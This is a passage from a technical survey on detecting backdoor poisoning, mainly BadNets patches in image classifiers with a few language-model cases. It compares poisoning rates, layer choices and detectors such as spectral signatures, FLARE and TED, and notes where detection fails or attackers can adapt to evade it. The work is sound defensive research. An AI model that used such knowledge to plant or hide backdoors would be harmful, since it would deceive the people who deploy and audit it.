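| Llama 3.1 | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 |

The AUROC includes only prompts on which the model behaved as expected, so the low early scores are not simply due to triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor. On Gemma, detection kept improving after the success rate levelled off at 98%. The experiment varied training length rather than the poisoning rate and used text rather than images, but it shows that even when a detector has clean statistics, its performance depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the trigger.

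If a network already learns the patch well at the lowest poisoning rate tested, raising the rate should make little difference to a detector based on the separation of hidden activations. This fits the results of Subedar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC showed no steady trend between poisoning rates of 10% and 50%.

### When more poison hides the patch

A higher poisoning rate can make poisoned examples harder to find for detectors that compare each example with its nearest neighbours. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested several such detectors on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. When there are only a few poisoned examples, they look isolated because most of their neighbours are clean. Once there are enough of them, their nearest neighbours are other poisoned examples, so they look normal.

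At a 10% poisoning rate, about 102 examples in a batch of 1,024 are poisoned. All 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned example can be poisoned too, but most of its 256 nearest neighbours must be clean. Raising the number of neighbours from 16 to 256 substantially improved detection at this rate.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the scores, estimates how many dimensions the data occupy around an example. At lower poisoning rates, poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones. At 10%, they scored lower so consistently that the AUROC fell to about 0.01. The score still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but a defender who did not know the rate would have flagged the clean examples.

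Spectral signatures show a similar reversal once poisoned images outnumber clean ones under the target label. For Tiny ImageNet, this happens when only 0.5% of the dataset is poisoned, so the detector can fail even when the overall poisoning rate is low.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of BadNets patches mostly use poisoning rates at which the network learns the patch easily. For example, the lowest rate Tamang tested on CIFAR-10 was 1% of the dataset, or ε ≈ 9%, and the attack already worked well at that rate. These tests do not cover the range in which spectral signatures failed for Hayase and colleagues.

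*FLARE* varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 2% to 10% of the dataset and detected nearly all the poisoned images at every rate, with almost no false alarms. The tests included three versions of BadNets. When all the poisoned images have one target label, these rates correspond to an ε of about 17% to 50%. The researchers chose a range in which every attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about weakly learned patches.

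*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) provides evidence of the learning effect from a different kind of defence, which adds a branch to the network to absorb the backdoor during training so that the main network does not learn it. The branch learns the backdoor faster when more of the training data is poisoned. With 1% poison, the defence still worked against BadNets, but accuracy on clean images was lower. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the weak attack being harder to distinguish from ordinary features that the network also learns easily.

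Keenan and colleagues tested poisoning rates as low as 0.1% of the dataset, but these tests did not include BadNets. All the defences scored better at higher rates. At 0.1%, the best version of functional attribution among those that score inputs one at a time had an average defence effectiveness rate of 0.63, and the strongest existing defence had 0.59.

These scores may understate how well detection works at low poisoning rates, because even a perfect defence scores little above 0.5 if the attack rarely works. For example, completely stopping an attack that succeeds 26% of the time would score 0.63. The higher scores at higher rates may therefore come partly from stronger attacks rather than better detection.

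The choice of rate also affects comparisons between papers, because a method can score worse in a later paper that tests it at a lower, harder rate. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) deliberately uses low rates in its main tests of methods that decide whether a model has a backdoor. It notes that the original papers on the older methods used much higher rates and reported much better results. When the researchers raised the rate to 10%, one older method, MMBD, detected between 66% and 98% of the backdoors from four attacks, none of them BadNets.

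A higher poisoning rate does not help detection much if the representations of clean and poisoned data hardly differ. In Improta's tests on insecure code without a trigger, spectral signatures performed better as the poisoning rate rose, but even at 20% the best F1 score was only 0.34.

None of these studies measures detection when less than 1% of the dataset carries a BadNets patch. The evidence at those lower rates still comes mainly from Tran and colleagues (2018) and Hayase and colleagues (2021), who both used CIFAR-10.

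### Estimating an unknown rate

A defender usually has to choose a detector and its settings without knowing the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues, who tested spectral signatures on code models, suggest that an unusually high test score can reveal heavy poisoning. If the test data also contain the trigger, a backdoored model correctly predicts the false outputs paired with it and scores well above published results for the same task, but the difference is negligible when the poisoning rate is low.

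A rise in measured accuracy would be a weak sign of poisoning in an accurate image classifier. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network classifies 92.5% of clean images correctly and gives every patched image the attacker's label. If 10% of the test images carried the patch and that false label, measured accuracy would rise to only 93.25%. If 1% did, it would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy varied by more than that between training runs.

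## How the choice of layer changes what can be detected

The defender can still choose which layer to examine after training, when the poisoning rate and how strongly the network learned the patch are already fixed. The mean shift Δ and the variation of clean target-class images in the direction of Δ both change from layer to layer. A layer is useful for detection if Δ is large compared with that variation.

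### One patched image in a residual network

This example follows the patched airplane through the residual network (ResNet) used by Tran and colleagues. Each residual unit adds the output of two convolutional layers to its own input, so a signal can also pass through unchanged. The network has three groups of five units. The table is based on the usual design for CIFAR-10, with 3-by-3 filters and a grid that halves in width at the start of the second and third groups. The last column gives the receptive field, the width of the square of pixels that can affect one activation.

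| Stage | Filters | Positions per filter | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 | 1,024 | 3 pixels |
| End of first group | 16 | 1,024 | 23 pixels |
| End of second group | 32 | 256 | 61 pixels |
| End of third group | 64 | 64 | 137 pixels, wider than the image |

After the first convolution, the grey pixel can affect 9 positions in each filter's output, or 144 of 16,384 activations. Edges and colours in ordinary photographs make all of these activations vary. Suppose they vary independently with variance 1, and the pixel shifts all 144 by one standard deviation. Two clean images are then typically 181.0 units apart, while a patched image and a clean one are 181.4 apart. Someone who knew which activations the pixel affects could add up the 144 shifts, but a defender has to find them among the other 16,240. Random flips and translations of the training images also move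 the pixel, which reduces the average shift at any one position.

In the middle layers, filters respond to more specific patterns, and training amplifies the response to the patch. A filter that responds strongly to the patch and weakly to everything else lengthens Δ and reduces the clean variation along it. The response can also spread as receptive fields grow, and by the third group every position can respond to a pixel anywhere in the image. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* that backdoored networks develop short-cuts from shallow to deep layers, which fits a patch signal that bypasses the layers' gradual combining of parts into objects.

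The last layers turn features into evidence for a class, which can make detection easier or harder. Clean birds become more alike, so a given difference between them and the patched airplanes stands out more. But the patched airplanes also lose airplane features and move towards the birds, so that difference may shrink.

### Average pooling

After the last residual unit, the network averages each filter's output over all 64 positions. This divides a response at a single position by 64, but it also reduces the variation among clean inputs, so the separation usually shrinks by less than a factor of 64.

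Suppose the clean responses at different positions are independent with variance 1, and the patch raises the response by one standard deviation at q of the 64 positions. The average over all 64 positions rises by q/64 and has a clean standard deviation of 1/8, so the patch shifts the pooled response by q/8 standard deviations. Before pooling, a detector that averaged only the affected positions would measure a shift of √q standard deviations.

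| Positions that respond to the patch | Best possible shift before pooling | Shift after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 64 | 8 | 8 |

Pooling does not reduce the separation if the response to the trigger has spread over the whole grid, but it reduces the separation by a factor of 8 if the response is at a single position. If clean responses at different positions rise and fall together, averaging removes less of their variation, and the reduction can approach a factor of 64. However, pooling leaves 64 numbers per image instead of 4,096, which makes the covariance much easier to estimate.

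### Layer comparisons by the original authors

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues detected more poison when they used only the last hidden layer than when they included earlier ones. They suggest that early layers capture low-level features that are less likely to indicate poison and may only add noise. Their network had only four layers, so they had few to choose from.

Tran and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked on many of the later layers of their ResNet but not on raw pixels. The second-to-last residual unit gave the best results on average, but another layer may work better for a particular patch. The unit's position before average pooling may explain part of its advantage.

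### The layer where the gap is widest

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, measured the gap at every layer of the networks they studied. They averaged each layer's representations of some clean target-class images and computed the cosine similarity between this average and the representations of other images. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

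In the second half of the network, clean target images moved towards the average first, and patched images followed in later layers. The gap between the two groups was widest in the layers between these shifts. For BadNets on traffic signs, the gap had nearly closed by the last layer before the fully connected ones, the layer many detectors use.

The researchers use this pattern to choose layers without any patched images:

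1. For each layer in the second half of the network, average the trusted images of a class and compute their mean cosine similarity to that average.
2. Find the layer where the mean similarity rises most from the layer before.
3. For each trusted image, add up the similarities at that layer and the two before it.
4. Flag a new input if its sum for the predicted class is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the trusted mean.

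With a 2-by-2-pixel patch and 5% of the dataset poisoned, this test caught 99.4% of patched CIFAR-10 images and flagged 1.4% of clean ones. On traffic signs, Jebreel and colleagues also compared the usual layer with the selected layers for three detectors:

| Detector | Patched caught, usual layer | Clean flagged, usual layer | Patched caught, selected layers | Clean flagged, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
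| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 8.8% | 96.3% | 7.7% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 2.6% | 86.2% | 2.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 1.3% | 4.9% | 99.99% | 6.2% |

At the usual layer, activation clustering flagged a larger share of clean images than of patched ones, so it had probably chosen the wrong cluster. Part of its improvement with the change of layer may come from choosing the right cluster. But the cosine test, which does not choose between clusters, improved even more.

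The researchers also tested each of the ten layers of a ResNet-18, using an attack that gives every image its own visible trigger. The cosine test caught 61.1% of triggered inputs at layer 5, 99.7% at layer 8 and 2.4% at layer 10. The three-layer version caught 99.1% against the same attack, but that fell to 53.1% when they replaced cosine similarity with ordinary distance. This suggests the direction of a representation is more informative than its length, as Tran and colleagues also found.

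The last layer can still be best for a method that classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested one such method on ten clean ResNet-18 networks and ten backdoored with a BadNets patch that worked on one source class. The method detected 74% of the backdoored networks when it used the ninth convolutional layer, 88% with the thirteenth and 96% with the last. Its accuracy on clean networks also rose, from 88% to 96%. The method has no patched images to compare with clean ones, so these results do not show which layer separates the two most.

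### When every class has a different target

The best layer also depends on the labels the attacker assigns. If the attacker labels every patched image "bird", the patch alone predicts the label. The attacker can instead label each patched image as the next class, so that patched airplanes become automobiles and patched automobiles become birds. Patched images then have all ten labels equally often, so the patch helps predict the label only when the network combines it with the object.

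The final linear layer cannot combine them on its own. Suppose the patch adds the same vector δ to every image's last hidden representation. Turning class 1 into class 2 requires

(w₂ − w₁) · δ > m₁,

where m₁ is the clean image's margin for class 1 over class 2. Turning class 2 into class 3 requires (w₃ − w₂) · δ > m₂, and so on until class 10 becomes class 1. When the ten inequalities are added together, the left side is zero, because each weight vector appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The right side is positive if the network classifies the clean images correctly, so no single δ can work.

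The patch must therefore shift different source classes in different directions by the last hidden layer. Earlier layers can respond to the patch in the same way for every source class, but once the network has combined this response with information about the object, the shared response no longer helps to predict the label, and deeper layers may discard it.

The layer study in *FLARE*, which used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, fits this account. When the patch shifted the prediction for each class to the next class, t-SNE plots separated patched images from clean ones more clearly at layers such as 6 and 10 than in deeper layers. The network also learned this backdoor more slowly than one with a single target. The attack success rate approached 100% within the first ten epochs with a single target, but remained below the accuracy on clean images with ten targets.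 Maps of the image regions that most affected the prediction centred on the patch in the single-target attack and on other parts of the image in the ten-target attack.

Like other t-SNE plots, these are weak evidence about distance. They also show only 2,000 images, of which about 200 carry the patch, or about 20 for each of the ten target labels. With so few points, the patched images could look mixed in with the clean ones even if a detector that examined one label at a time could separate them.

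The label mapping alone does not remove the separation. Chen and colleagues used the same mapping on MNIST and detected nearly all the poisoned images from the activations of the last hidden layer. Their network is shallow, so it may combine the patch and the digit too late for any further layers to discard the patch response. The detector of Subedar and colleagues also worked on CIFAR-10 under this mapping.

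### Clustering all layers together

The method proposed in *FLARE* uses activations from the whole network:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. For each activation a, use the mean μ and variance σ² stored by the network's normalisation layers to compute how common that value is: exp(−(a − μ)²/2σ²) / √(2πσ²).
2. For each filter, keep the lowest result at any position. Join the results from all layers into one vector per image.
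3. Reduce the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and cluster them by density.
4. Check whether the larger of the two main clusters stays in one piece as the density threshold rises. If not, drop the last remaining layer and repeat from step 3.
5. Flag whichever of the two clusters survives over the wider range of densities.

Step 2 avoids the dilution of average pooling because an extreme response at one position keeps its full strength. But clean images also have extreme responses. Among 1,024 independent values from a normal distribution, the most extreme is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the patch response has to be larger than that to stand out.

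Step 4 drops deep layers because they separate the clean classes, and the method requires all clean images to form one cluster. The method clusters the whole dataset at once, so it can still work when patched images outnumber clean ones under the target label.

*FLARE* reports that this method found every BadNets image on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whether the attacker labelled the patched images as one target class, the next class or random classes. It flagged no clean images in those tests, but it flagged 2.9% of the images in an unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet. Raising the threshold in step 4 from its default of 0.02 to 0.05 caused the method to flag 40.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images when the attacker labelled each patched image as the next class.

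### Combining scores from several layers

A defender with trusted data can instead compute a Mahalanobis distance at each layer and either add up the scores or keep the highest. The better choice depends on how many layers respond to the patch. Suppose 17 layers give independent scores that follow a bell curve on clean inputs, and the defender accepts false alarms on 1% of clean inputs:

| Effect of the patch on the scores | Caught by the sum | Caught by the highest score |
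|---|---|---|
| Raises one layer by 4 standard deviations | 9% | 78% |
| Raises every layer by 1 standard deviation | 96% | 19% |

The best single layer in the first row would catch 95% by itself, but the defender would have to know which layer to use. This calculation assumes that layers are independent. In a real network, each layer receives the previous layer's output, so summing over layers cancels less of the clean variation than the calculation assumes.

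*DUP* (2025) selects layers in language models by measuring how well each one separates the classes and keeping the best. It combines the Mahalanobis distances from those layers, then adds a spectral score. Like the method of Jebreel and colleagues, it relies on the assumption that layers where classes separate clearly are also good for detecting a backdoor.

Joining representations from several layers into one long vector can do much worse than using a single layer. *Defending the Edge* (2025) compared the options for a defence in federated learning:

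| Representation | Accuracy on clean data | Attack success after the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 90.9% | 10.6% |
| Penultimate layer | 87.2% | 1.4% |
| Early, middle and penultimate layers joined | 91.5% | 92.8% |

The paper attributes the failure to the extra dimensions, in which ordinary differences between clients hide the malicious ones. Filtering a dataset is a different task, but any distance summed over many uninformative activations has the same problem.

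### Following an input's neighbours

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, developed TED, which examines how an input's nearest trusted neighbours change from layer to layer:

1. Take the same number of trusted images from each class.
2. At each layer, sort them by their distance from the new input.
3. Record the rank of the first image that belongs to the predicted class.
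4. Compare the sequence of ranks with those of trusted images, using an outlier detector based on PCA.

Ranks have the same scale at every layer, unlike distances, which depend on the number of activations. With ten trusted images from each of ten classes, the nearest trusted bird would have an average rank of about 9 if a layer's activations were unrelated to class. For a clean bird image, this rank should move towards 1 as the layers begin to separate the classes. A patched airplane may be surrounded mostly by airplanes in the middle layers, which places the nearest bird further down the list, and then move towards the birds in the last layers.

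Mo and colleagues left out BadNets because existing detectors already handled such attacks almost perfectly. Le and colleagues, who developed TED++, tested both methods on it with a ResNet-18. The table gives the AUROC for different numbers of trusted images per class:

| Trusted images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
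| 20 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.960 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.938 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.949 | 0.923 | 0.891 |

TED needs few trusted images to detect a simple patch. With small trusted sets, its AUROC fell below 0.7 only on other attacks. On Tiny ImageNet with five images per class, TED scored 0.810 on BadNets and TED++ scored 0.882. IBD-PSC, which amplifies activations and checks whether the prediction stays the same, scored 0.951, so following neighbours, as TED and TED++ do, is not always the best way to detect a patch.

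TED can miss an input that is far from every trusted image, because the nearest trusted image may still belong to the predicted class. Le and colleagues saw this with a Trojan trigger on CIFAR-10. Triggered inputs moved away from the clean images in the middle layers and rejoined them near the end, much as Jebreel and colleagues had measured. The distance limit in TED++ catches these inputs in the layers where they are far from the clean images. *TED-LaST* (2025) warns that attackers can also adapt their backdoors to evade TED.

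TED seems to need only some of the layers in a deep network. Mo and colleagues found that its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% when they used only some of the convolutional layers to detect a backdoor whose trigger varied between images. TED can do without fewer layers in a shallow network. In a network with four convolutional layers, its AUROC against an attack that pastes parts of images together was 0.742 with only those layers and 0.985 when the researchers added the outputs of the activation functions and linear layers.

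### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each into a vector called a token. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel tiles gives 196 tokens. A small trigger can fit inside one tile, so that it initially changes only one token. Attention lets each token use information from all the others, so the trigger can affect every token after one attention layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to spread the effect across the whole image.

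Averaging the tokens in a detector dilutes the trigger's signal, just as average pooling does. If clean tokens vary independently, averaging cuts the signal-to-noise ratio of a response confined to one of the 196 tokens by a factor of 14. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which collects information from the other tokens and determines the label. A detector can use this token to avoid the averaging, but the token carries no information about the trigger until attention has copied it there.

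*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* traces the trigger's direction through the layers and finds qualitatively different patterns for fixed patches and for stealthy triggers spread over the image. A layer that works for detecting one kind of trigger may therefore not work for the other. The tracing requires knowledge of the trigger, so it can show where a patch signal is present but not whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger could find it there. The paper also proposes a detector that examines only the model's weights, but this detector is designed for stealthy triggers rather than patches.
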